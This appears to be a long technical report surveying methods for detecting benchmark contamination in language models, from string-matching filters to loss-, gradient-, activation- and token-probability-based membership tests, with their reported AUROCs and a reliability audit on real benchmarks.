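Spiesberger and colleagues also reviewed the checks described in nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. All the named methods match strings. The n-gram windows range from 10 to 20, longer than the eight tokens that worked best in ConTAM. Anthropic described exact matching, substring matching and 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5. Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but gave no details. Newer releases either do not describe such checks or refer to older documents.

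Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several of these filters and applied them to the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The test is somewhat harsh on the filters because Olmo's developers had already filtered part of the data for matching strings, so the remaining duplicates were the ones that string matching tends to miss.

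Some developers of open models publish more detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a scan of all the training data for a family of open models against 208 benchmarks. The scan gives more weight to rare n-grams and requires closer matches for short items. In the most affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched. The exposed fraction of a benchmark can still be high, because in a dataset of a million documents, 0.026% is 260, enough to include all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

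*HRM-Text* (2026) tests whether overlap with the training data affects the score. Its developers divided the benchmark items into four overlapping groups by how much they overlapped with the training data, then checked whether the model's accuracy in each group differed from what they would expect by chance. They found no significant contamination in their 0.6-billion-parameter model. But they required a significant difference in all four groups, which makes false alarms rare but lowers the test's power.

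A check can also miss a leak because of a software error or because it covers the wrong stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) focused its check on midtraining, a late phase of pretraining, because models memorize most strongly near the end of training. A preprocessing error caused the first version of its tool to fail on the SQuAD v2 benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues later found copies of ZebraLogic in the data for reinforcement learning, a later stage.

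Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's general reasoning. They could find the copies only because the Olmo team had published the data. They warn readers not to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models with private training data.

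## What does access to the weights add?

White-box detection can in principle be at least as good as gray-box detection, but researchers disagree about whether a model's internals contain further evidence of exposure. Many of the reported gains come from comparisons between seen and unseen texts that differ in date, topic or style.

### The argument that the loss is enough

A model's loss on an item is the error that training reduces. For a text, it is the log-probability with the sign reversed, so a gray-box auditor can compute it. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that under certain assumptions the best membership test needs nothing from the model except this loss. (They count access to the loss as black-box.)

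Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of a particular set is

P(weights) ∝ exp(−total loss on the training items / T)

where T measures how random the training is. Adding an item with loss ℓ to the training data multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ/T), and no other property of the weights matters. For a given set of other training items, comparing the probabilities with and without the item gives

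log-odds of exposure = log-odds before the test + (τ − ℓ) / T

Here τ is the item's typical loss in models that have not seen it. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability of exposure, T is 1, and the loss is 1 below τ, the probability rises to 73%. Since τ is lower for easy sentences, the auditor needs a separate τ for each item, and the loss from a single model doesn't provide one.

### Estimating the typical loss with many models

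With enough computing power, a researcher can estimate an item's typical loss by training other models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) with 128 reference models for each test. They trained each reference model on a random half of a pool of web texts, so about half of the models had seen any given text. They then checked whether the target model's loss on the text looked more like the losses of models that had seen it or those that had not. Random selection ensures that the seen and unseen texts come from the same distribution.

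Hayes and colleagues tested models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for its size. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Repeating data helped more, raising the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74 when a 44-million-parameter model saw half the data twice instead of all of it once.

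If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.74. The smallest detectable exposed fraction of a 198-item benchmark would then be about 0.24 by the planning formula. For the billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.553, this fraction would be about 0.94.

These results are for ordinary web texts that mostly appeared once, and a heavily copied benchmark would be easier to detect. Still, they show that a loss-based test isn't strong under typical training conditions, even with large resources. An outside auditor would also struggle to repeat the method on a leading model, because it requires training many comparable models on similar data.

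### The case for using the weights

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show that when a model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the probability of its weights depends on the training loss and also on the gradients and curvature of the loss. Curvature is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. Suri, Zhang and Evans argue that the probability depends on the training loss alone only under a special procedure with added noise and steps that shrink towards zero. Developers instead use variants of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in steps of substantial size on small random batches of data.

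Their best test therefore adds further terms to the loss. The two most important are

size of the item's pull on the weights = ‖H⁻¹g‖²

alignment with the other data = (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g)

where g is the gradient for the item, G is the average gradient for the other training items, and H is the matrix of curvatures. An auditor needs the weights to calculate these terms. The derivation has its own assumptions, including that training has settled near a minimum of the loss and that removing one item doesn't change the curvature. A language model that sees most of its data only once may not meet them.

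Suri and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers, not language models. On a classifier of shopping records, it had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 13.7% of the seen records, while LiRA found 4.7%. LiRA did better on images of digits, and on images of clothing the difference was within the variation between models.

The method also requires every other training record, and its performance drops sharply without them. Access to those records doesn't fully explain the gain, because a loss-based test that also used them scored 0.74 on a smaller version of the shopping task, compared with 0.79 for this method. But an auditor with all the other records already has something close to corpus access. The work shows that weights can add information, but it doesn't give outsiders a practical way to extract it from a large language model.

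### Classifiers trained on activations

Methods for language models replace this calculation with signals that are easier to obtain. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, look for contamination in the activations of models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a base model on clean data and another on data that includes test items.
2. Run the test items through both copies and find the layer, or processing stage, where their activations differ most.
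3. Train a small neural network on the activations at that layer, with labels for which copy produced them.
4. Give the network the activations of a suspect model and read its output as the probability of contamination.

The auditor needs the base model, the test items and clean fine-tuning data to create the labeled examples by fine-tuning. In the main experiment, Tu and colleagues leaked half of the GSM8K test set to a copy of Llama 2 7B. DICE had an AUROC of 1.00 on the leaked half. The best gray-box method, Min-K%, scored 0.92. It averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. When the leaked items were paraphrases, DICE still scored 0.995 on the original items, while every gray-box method scored below 0.35.

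However, the positive examples all came from the contaminated copy and the negative ones from the clean copy, so the network may have learned to distinguish the two copies without detecting whether either had seen a particular item. It scored 0.999 on the other half of GSM8K, which the contaminated copy had never seen. Tu and colleagues consider this a success, because they also want to detect training on similar problems. But in a copy whose fine-tuning data was 10% leaked items, accuracy was 94.1% on the seen half and 15.7% on the unseen half, compared with about 5% on each in the clean copy. A detector that flags both halves can't show how much of the benchmark leaked or how much the score changed.

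### Gradient features

Further training on a text should change a model's weights less if the model has already been trained on that text. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect texts from the training data. The method attaches untrained adapters to the model, runs one text through it and calculates the gradients for the adapter weights, without updating any weights. It then summarizes each gradient matrix with eight numbers, which describe the size of the gradients, the position of the largest ones and how concentrated they are.

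For example, if a matrix contained one gradient of size 5 and nine of size 1, the average size would be 1.4, and the largest 10% would account for 5/14, or 36%, of the total. A small neural network learns from labeled texts which combinations of these numbers indicate exposure.

The main experiments used 30% of each dataset as labeled examples. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts about events before and after a cutoff date, the method had an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.82 for the best gray-box method, a refined version of Min-K%. An auditor would rarely have reliable labels for a model whose training data is secret. When Zhang and colleagues used the refined Min-K% scores to guess the labels, the AUROC fell to 0.86, still above the gray-box result.

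A classifier trained on WikiMIA scored only 0.68 on a collection of arXiv papers, and one trained on the arXiv papers scored 0.66 on WikiMIA. This suggests the classifiers partly learn features of the collection they were trained on. Other methods use different internal signals, such as attention in *AttenMIA* (2026) and changes caused by gradient steps in *G-Drift MIA* (2026).

### Brief fine-tuning

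Another approach is to fine-tune the model briefly and measure what changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, a different team from the one behind the gradient method, call their version fine-tuned score deviation. The auditor collects about 100 texts that the model can't have seen, for instance because their authors published them after its release, and fine-tunes the model on them. The auditor then scores each suspect text before and after:

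deviation = score before fine-tuning − score after fine-tuning

The score can be perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Fine-tuning on unseen texts usually lowers perplexity more for other unseen texts in the same field than for texts in the pretraining data. A text whose perplexity falls from 20 to 12 is therefore more likely to be unseen than one whose perplexity falls from 20 to 18. On WikiMIA, the method reached an AUROC of 0.92 for LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.65 for the best gray-box score.

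An auditor can use fine-tuning to test for contamination without inspecting the weights, because some commercial APIs let customers fine-tune a model and see token probabilities. Hayes and colleagues warn, however, that the new data used in fine-tuning may make conclusions about contamination less valid. If the new texts are all recent, for example, the model may simply become better at predicting recent texts.

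Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, fine-tune the model on the benchmark itself and measure how the relations between its items change. They represent each item by its activations in the last layer, and measure the squared distance between every pair of items before fine-tuning (d) and after (d′). In the simplest version, each pair contributes

exp(−d) × |d′ − d|

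so changes between items that were originally close count more. If a pair's squared distance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it contributes about 0.24. The method adds up all pairs, divides by a normalizing factor and reverses the sign. The result is the kernel divergence score, and a higher score indicates more contamination.

The calculation needs no labeled data. Choi and colleagues tested the score by mixing seen and unseen texts in known proportions, from 0% to 100% seen. Across three datasets, its average rank correlation with the seen share was 0.990, only slightly above the 0.966 for ordinary perplexity. The score is relative, so it doesn't estimate the seen share itself. Choi and colleagues recommend it for ranking different benchmarks, but they calculated the correlations by varying the seen share within one dataset at a time. Two benchmarks could respond differently to fine-tuning for reasons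 unrelated to exposure.

### Do the gains survive on matched texts?

WikiMIA is a poor test of any of these methods because its seen and unseen texts come from different periods. *Excess Separability* reports that a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart with about 86% accuracy. The table compares AUROCs under weaker and stronger controls for such differences.

| Method | Seen and unseen texts | AUROC of the method | Best gray-box AUROC |
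|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient features | WikiMIA | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Gradient features | WikiMIA without years | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned score deviation | WikiMIA | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned score deviation | WikiMIA with every year changed to 2023 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned score deviation | 20 parts of the Pile | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Activation probe | PubMedQA, random split, one copy | 0.54 | 0.53 |
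| Activation probe | CommonsenseQA, random split, two copies | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Removing the years lowered the gradient method's AUROC but widened its lead over the gray-box scores. The topics of the two groups still differ, so this doesn't settle the question.

The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, an open text collection. The result on the Pile is the best evidence for a real gain, because the gray-box scores there were close to chance, as expected if the texts were well matched. An AUROC of 0.63 is still modest. By the same conversion as before, an audit of 198 items with that AUROC could detect an exposed fraction of about 0.39.

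Results on MIMIR, another test set drawn from the Pile, are less favorable. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* reports that fine-tuned score deviation did worse on average than Min-K% for all five models. The gradient method had the best average, but on the Wikipedia part it beat the best gray-box score for only one model. The texts may not have been well matched either, since perplexity alone had an average AUROC of 0.73 for Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.50 for the same model in the Pile experiment in the table. Choi and colleagues also tested kernel divergence on six parts of the Pile and found an average rank correlation of 0.944, but reported no gray-box result for comparison.

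The last two rows of the table have the strictest control because they come from a model whose developers inserted a random subset of benchmark items into its training data. Liu and colleagues' probe, a linear classifier, scored 0.70 on WikiMIA with another model but barely above chance with this one.

*Excess Separability* extends this test to 7 and 50 copies of items from PIQA, using a new procedure that compares how well a probe separates the items at different layers. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in a correction. That test used items copied 7 times, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. The procedure can't detect a signal equally strong in every layer, and it detects only linear patterns, so a different probe might still find a signal. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark for membership inference, is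 designed to control for confounding differences.

For an auditor without the training data, the most dependable benefit of the weights may be the ability to run experiments. The auditor can train a copy of the model on a random half of a new set of items, as Shihab and colleagues did with small models, and test a detector on both halves. This provides the labeled examples that gradient classifiers need and an estimate of the detector's power. The estimate will probably be too high, because the copy was trained on the items so recently. If the detector fails this easier test, a negative result on the real benchmark is very weak evidence that the model was not trained on it.

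## What can be found from token probabilities?

Tests based on token probabilities differ mainly in what they compare those probabilities with. Some score one item at a time against a general standard of difficulty, while others compare a whole dataset with a shuffled, unseen or rewritten version.

### Scores for single items

The most basic score is the mean loss over a text's N tokens:

mean loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the earlier tokens)

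The auditor flags a text if its loss is below a cutoff. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, warn that this wrongly flags many simple texts. One correction uses zlib, a standard file-compression program:

zlib ratio = perplexity / size of the compressed text in bits

Some versions of the zlib ratio use the loss instead of the perplexity. A line that repeats one phrase ten times is easy to predict, but it also compresses to very few bits, so its ratio is not especially low. Zlib corrects only crudely for predictability because it exploits repeated strings but not grammar or common knowledge. A second language model that never saw the text would be a better baseline, if the auditor can find one. Maini and colleagues used small models trained on synthetic or freely licensed text for this purpose.

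Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, which ignores the easy words. It averages the log-probabilities of only the k% least likely tokens:

Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(token, given the earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the E tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, and training on the text makes those words more predictable. Shi and colleagues set k to 20 after trying values from 10 to 50. The table gives invented probabilities for two ten-word sentences, with each word treated as one token.

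| Seen sentence | Probability | Unseen sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | The | 0.20 |
| observatory | 0.03 | museum | 0.02 |
| retired | 0.05 | closed | 0.20 |
| its | 0.40 | at | 0.40 |
| brass | 0.05 | five | 0.30 |
| telescope | 0.60 | on | 0.50 |
| in | 0.30 | Monday | 0.30 |
| 1931 | 0.04 | because | 0.20 |
| after | 0.10 | of | 0.80 |
| frost | 0.05 | bees | 0.0001 |

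The mean loss is about 2.2 for both sentences, so it doesn't distinguish them. With k at 20, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely words in each sentence. In the seen sentence these are "observatory" (−3.51) and "1931" (−3.22), which give a score of −3.36. In the unseen sentence they are "bees" (−9.21) and "museum" (−3.91), which give −6.56. The seen sentence scores higher, as it should. If the museum had closed because of rain instead of bees, the unseen sentence would have contained no very unlikely word. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen texts made up of common words as seen.

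Min-K% can be only slightly better than plain loss at detecting contamination. Shi and colleagues continued training LLaMA 7B on 27 million tokens that included 200 items from each of four benchmarks. Min-K% separated these items from held-out ones with an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the loss. When they lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its original value, the average for Min-K% fell to 0.64. The learning rate therefore affected detection much more than the choice between the two scores. Longer texts were also easier to detect, so contamination is harder to find in benchmarks with short questions.

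Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, start from a different idea. They argue that training tends to place each training text at a local peak of probability, where any small change makes the text less likely. Their derivation is for continuous data, and they checked it on an image model by altering single pixels. Language consists of separate tokens, so they adapted the idea by comparing each actual token with the alternatives:

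z = (log p(actual token) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by each token's probability. The Min-K%++ score is the average of the lowest k% of the z values.

Suppose the actual word has a probability of 0.2. If nine other words share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual word is the model's top choice and z is 2. If one other word has the whole 0.8, the model strongly favors that word and z is −2. Min-K% gives the actual word the same score in both cases. A newer score, *Gap-K%* (2026), measures the gap between the model's top choice and the actual token.

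Neighborhood comparison tests for a peak by changing the text itself. A second language model replaces some of the words, for instance "frost" with "ice", and the auditor calculates

neighborhood score = loss on the original − mean loss on the altered copies

The score is the original text's loss minus the average loss of copies with some words replaced. If the original has a loss of 2.2 and the copies average 2.9, the score is −0.7. A seen text should have an unusually low score, but unseen texts can also score below zero because replacing words often makes a sentence less natural. Shi and colleagues note that the method is identical to DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text. A benchmark item written by a language model could therefore score low even if the tested model had never seen it.

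None of these scores has a natural cutoff, so the auditor has to set one using uncontaminated controls. A high score for one item means only that the text is more predictable than expected under the chosen standard.

### Whether the model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for separate clean controls by using the order of the items. (Its "black box" includes log-probabilities, so this is gray-box access in this report's terms.) Benchmark authors publish the items as a file, often in an arbitrary order. Even a model that never saw the file may give some orders a higher probability than others, such as those that put similar items together, but an arbitrary published order is no more likely than a random shuffle to be one of them. A model trained on the file may have learned which item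 follows which, in which case it will give the published order a higher probability than random shuffles.

The auditor joins the items into one long text, computes its log-probability, and repeats this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log-probability) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. If the model was not exposed to the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so p is at most 0.05 exactly 5% of the time, apart from ties. This holds for any model and any number of items, provided the published order is arbitrary.

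The basic test has two practical drawbacks. The p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. The published order also has to beat nearly every shuffle, including those that happen to suit the model. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the dataset into r consecutive blocks, or shards, and shuffle the items only within each shard. For each shard they compute

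s = log-probability of the published order − mean log-probability of the shuffled orders

A t-test then shows whether the average s is above zero:

t = mean of s / (standard deviation of s / √r)

With 50 shards, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is about 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. This version can detect a small preference for the published order if it is consistent across shards. About 25 shuffles per shard were enough in practice. However, the false-positive rate is approximate, because the t-test is exact only in the limit of large samples.

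To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. For the seven sets with at least ten copies, the sharded test gave p-values below one in a billion. For the three sets with a single copy, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test didn't detect them. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. A negative result therefore can't rule out a single copy, which was enough to raise some scores in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

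The test can also miss many copies if a developer shuffled the items before training, or if the training data contains scattered questions rather than the whole file. It can give a false positive if the benchmark's creators sorted the items by topic or numbered them. Oren and colleagues checked for false positives by running the test on models that can't have seen the benchmark. They excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged at least one of these models. If the order is arbitrary, a positive result is strong evidence that the training data contained a run of items in the published order, but it doesn't show how much of the benchmark leaked or whether the score changed.

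### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues pool many weak scores instead of looking for one strong score. In their tests on 20 parts of the Pile, no single score worked for every kind of text. Their method, dataset inference, compares a suspect dataset with texts that the model has certainly not seen:

1. Split the suspect texts and the unseen texts into two parts each, A and B.
2. Compute 52 scores for every text, many of them variants of the loss, zlib, Min-K% and neighborhood scores.
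3. On part A, fit a linear regression that predicts whether a text is suspect (0) or unseen (1). The regression gives more weight to the scores that best separate the two sets.
4. On part B, combine the scores with these weights and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average.

A regression on 52 scores will nearly always find some difference in part A by chance, so only a difference that reappears in part B counts as evidence. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was below 0.1 on all 20 subsets of the Pile. The method gave no false positives when Maini and colleagues compared two sets of unseen texts.

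The t-test detects any difference between the two sets, whether or not exposure caused it, so the unseen texts must come from the same distribution as the suspect ones. This condition is harder to meet than it seems. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided posts from a single blog into groups and fine-tuned a model on one of them. They then ran dataset inference on two other groups that the model had not seen. Every version of the test gave a p-value of 0.002 or lower, which falsely indicated exposure.

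The groups differed only slightly, since a classifier that saw only the text separated them with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59. But Zhao and colleagues took several passages from each post, and each post has its own topic, so the passages were not independent. Benchmark authors could avoid much of this problem by withholding a random sample of independently written items before publication. Without such a sample, a positive result may mean only that the two sets of texts differ.

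### Generating the comparison set

Zhao and colleagues generate a comparison set for datasets that have no unseen counterpart. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and fine-tune Llama 3 8B on some of them. The fine-tuned model is then given the beginning of each remaining passage and generates a new ending. The original endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings form the comparison set.

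A classifier could barely distinguish the generated endings from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.99 for paraphrases by GPT-4, which overused words such as "moreover". Even this small difference misled ordinary dataset inference, so Zhao and colleagues added a correction. They trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the suspect model's membership scores. If the second classifier is significantly better at telling original endings from generated ones, the model's probabilities contain information that the first classifier didn't find in the text.

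This extra information might still come from the difference between human and machine writing. For example, generated text is often easier to predict, so its loss alone can identify it as machine-written. Zhao and colleagues therefore count each membership score only in the direction that exposure would produce.

At a threshold of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for both seen and unseen texts from all 16 parts of the Pile on which it was tested, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The margin was narrow, with p-values as high as 0.04 for seen texts and as low as 0.06 for unseen texts. The test used 1,000 original and 1,000 generated endings, and the auditor needs more passages to train the generator and the classifiers. Many benchmarks are too small for this. A positive result means that the model responds differently to the original endings in a way that their wording doesn't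 seem to explain.

### Whether another example helps

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) measures how a model's probabilities change when it sees another item from the same dataset. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute the mean log-probability of each item twice, once alone and once after a randomly chosen item from the dataset:

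Δ = mean log-probability with the added item − mean log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If the added item lowers the log-probability of 83 items out of 100, the score is 83%.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model predict the text that follows, because it shows the style and format. If the model has already learned the dataset well, the example adds little and may interfere with memorized text. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because very varied datasets can score up to 60% even if the model wasn't trained on them. When they fine-tuned models on a dataset, its score rose above 90% in every case.

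An untrained model scores about 50% on any dataset, since the changes are random, so the score doesn't estimate the fraction of the dataset that the model saw. CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items, so a high score also doesn't show that the model saw the test items. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU, it also scored high on MMLU questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. They also found that OLMo 7B's scores were close to their final values after about 2% of the training steps, when the model had seen only a small part of its data. A model trained legitimately on a benchmark's practice questions could therefore have a high score even if no test question leaked.

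Zawalski and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.9% for separating seen from unseen datasets across 13 models. The unseen datasets were newer and included recent benchmarks and news, while the seen ones were parts of large training collections. This difference could account for some of the separation, so the fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that exposure raises the score. The method needs only two passes through the model per item, and about 100 items give a stable result.

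### Confidence in original and rewritten questions

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST* (Paired Confidence Significance Testing), compare each question with a rewritten version that has the same answer. The model under test answers both versions. The auditor then asks the model whether each of its answers is correct and records the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. For each pair, the difference is

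d = confidence on the original − confidence on the rewritten question

A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. With 400 questions, an average difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 3 and the p-value is about 0.001.

Min-K% and similar scores need a reasonably long passage that the model trained on. PaCoST can also work if training covered only a short answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Zhang, Lin and Wan fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to produce the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, but not the questions themselves. PaCoST gave p-values of 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on these questions, and p-values of 0.92 and 0.75 on 400 questions that the models had not trained on. It also worked with samples of 100 questions.

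A positive result means the model is more confident about the published wording than about the rewritten one. Exposure could explain this, but so could a rewrite that made the questions less clear. The test can also miss exposure that raises confidence equally on both versions, which is more likely if the training data contained paraphrases. The test applies to a whole benchmark and doesn't identify the leaked items. It also doesn't measure how much exposure distorts the score, because confidence can rise without any change in the number of correct answers.

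### Selecting items that several models have not seen

An auditor who suspects contamination may still want to compare models on the clean part of a benchmark. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) proposes JECS (Joint Envelope Conformal Selection) for this purpose. JECS selects items that probably weren't in any of the models' training data, and keeps the expected share of contaminated items among those selected at or below a chosen level.

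JECS starts with about 100 calibration items that all the models are known to have trained on. It can use any score for single items, such as Min-K%++. For each model and each benchmark item, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration items with a score no higher than the item's) / (number of calibration items + 1)

A small p-value means that the item looks less familiar to the model than almost all the known training items. JECS reverses the usual null hypothesis, so the null is that the model was trained on the item. Suppose that, of 99 calibration items, only one scores as low as the benchmark item for model A, and 30 do for model B. The p-values are then 0.02 and 0.31. JECS uses the larger value, 0.31, because an item is contaminated if even one of the models was trained on it.

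Taking the largest p-value is safe but very cautious. If eight models had all seen an item and their p-values were independent, the largest would be below 0.5 only about 0.4% of the time. JECS therefore uses the large p-values, which come mostly from contaminated items, to estimate how the maximum is distributed for such items. It uses this estimate to rescale the p-values, then chooses a cutoff that should keep the expected share of contaminated items below a target.

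Simpler approaches fail to meet such a target. In a simulation with four models and a limit of 10% contaminated items, Liu and colleagues first selected items for each model separately and kept those selected for all four. About 37% of the kept items were contaminated, compared with 4% for JECS. In a test with 16 fine-tuned copies of Pythia-6.9B, JECS found 45% of the clean items with rescaling and 9% without it.

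The guarantee holds only for large samples and depends on how well the calibration items match the contaminated benchmark items. Suitable items are hard to find when developers keep their training data secret, but Liu and colleagues suggest public practice sets and sources that the developers have disclosed. The method also covers only exact copies, so a selected item may still have leaked as a paraphrase. JECS tends to select items that look unfamiliar, and these may be harder than the rest of the benchmark. If so, the models' scores on them can still be compared with each other, but they don't estimate what the models would have scored on the full benchmark without exposure.

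### What commercial interfaces return

The methods need different kinds of probabilities.

| What the interface must return | Methods |
|---|---|
| The probability of each token in a text that the auditor supplies | Mean loss, zlib ratio, Min-K%, neighborhood comparison, ordering test, dataset inference, CoDeC |
| The probabilities of all possible next tokens | Min-K%++ |
| The probability of "Yes" as the model's reply | PaCoST |

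JECS requires the same access as its underlying score. The leading commercial APIs expose little or no probability information, as Lau and colleagues note, so outside auditors can't run most of these tests on them. An API that returns probabilities only for the tokens the model generates could support PaCoST, but not a test that scores an existing text. Min-K%++ requires the most information, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes that even GPT-3 did not provide the full set of probabilities it needs.

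If a service returns only text, an auditor can estimate some probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but this is expensive. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative for services that let customers fine-tune a model. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and compares its outputs on the rest before and after fine-tuning. The outputs change more if the model had already been trained on the dataset.

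## How reliable are probability-based tests on real benchmarks?

Researchers developed most probability-based tests on large text collections and on models without post-training. A real benchmark may have only a few hundred or a few thousand items, and most released models have gone through several stages of post-training. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of the tests under these conditions on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

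The three tests are dataset inference, which compares suspect texts with unseen ones; post-hoc dataset inference, which generates the comparison texts; and CoDeC, which checks whether a second item from a dataset helps the model predict the first. Each result is for one model and one split of a dataset, either the training split or a held-out test or validation split. Developers may legitimately train on a training split and often disclose that they did, so the researchers could check the tests against a known answer.

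| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC | Results where "not exposed" was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, samples of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 | 82% |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 | 50% |
| Polish models | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 | 77% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that always answers "not exposed". This rule would have been right 220 times out of 335 (66%), compared with 60% for the three tests together. A test can still be more useful than the rule at a lower accuracy, because the rule never finds contamination. Dataset inference beat the rule by a wide margin on the Pile and by a smaller one on the medical models.

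The counts may somewhat understate CoDeC's performance because they include its inconclusive scores, between 60% and 80%, as wrong. Zarzecki and colleagues also used default settings throughout and only four membership scores for dataset inference instead of the original 52. Careful tuning might improve the results.

### Benchmark-sized samples of the Pile

The first task used 2,000 documents per dataset from four parts of the Pile and four Pythia models. Dataset inference flagged 12 of the 16 seen sets and none of the 16 unseen ones. It missed the web pages from Common Crawl at every model size, with p-values of 0.95 to 1.00, which means the seen pages scored as less familiar than the unseen ones.

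CoDeC flagged all 32 sets. With the largest model, it scored the seen part of Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings, at 97% and the unseen part at 98%. This fits the earlier evidence that CoDeC measures familiarity with a kind of text rather than with particular items.

Post-hoc dataset inference missed all 16 seen sets and wrongly flagged the unseen posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, at every model size. The generator had too few documents to learn from, and its text was easy to recognize. A classifier that saw only the text separated real endings from generated ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Adding the model's membership scores barely changed the AUROC, because the difference between real and generated text masked any effect of exposure. For Common Crawl and the smallest model, it rose from 0.880 to 0.899, and for the seen part of Europarl it fell from 0.895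 to 0.890.

Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with comparison texts from the method's developers, who had trained the generator on nearly all of each Pile part. With this additional training data, the text-only AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. All four false alarms disappeared, but the test still lacked the power to detect nine of the 16 seen sets, including every one from Common Crawl and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For Stack Exchange, the p-value fell from 0.60 with the smallest model to 0.12 with the largest, just above the threshold of 0.1.

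### Benchmark splits and specialized models

The second task used OLMo 2, an open model family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists the GSM8K training questions among the family's midtraining data. The audit treated MMLU and the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP as unseen. Dataset inference flagged the training splits of all three benchmarks in all three models, making three correct detections and six false alarms.

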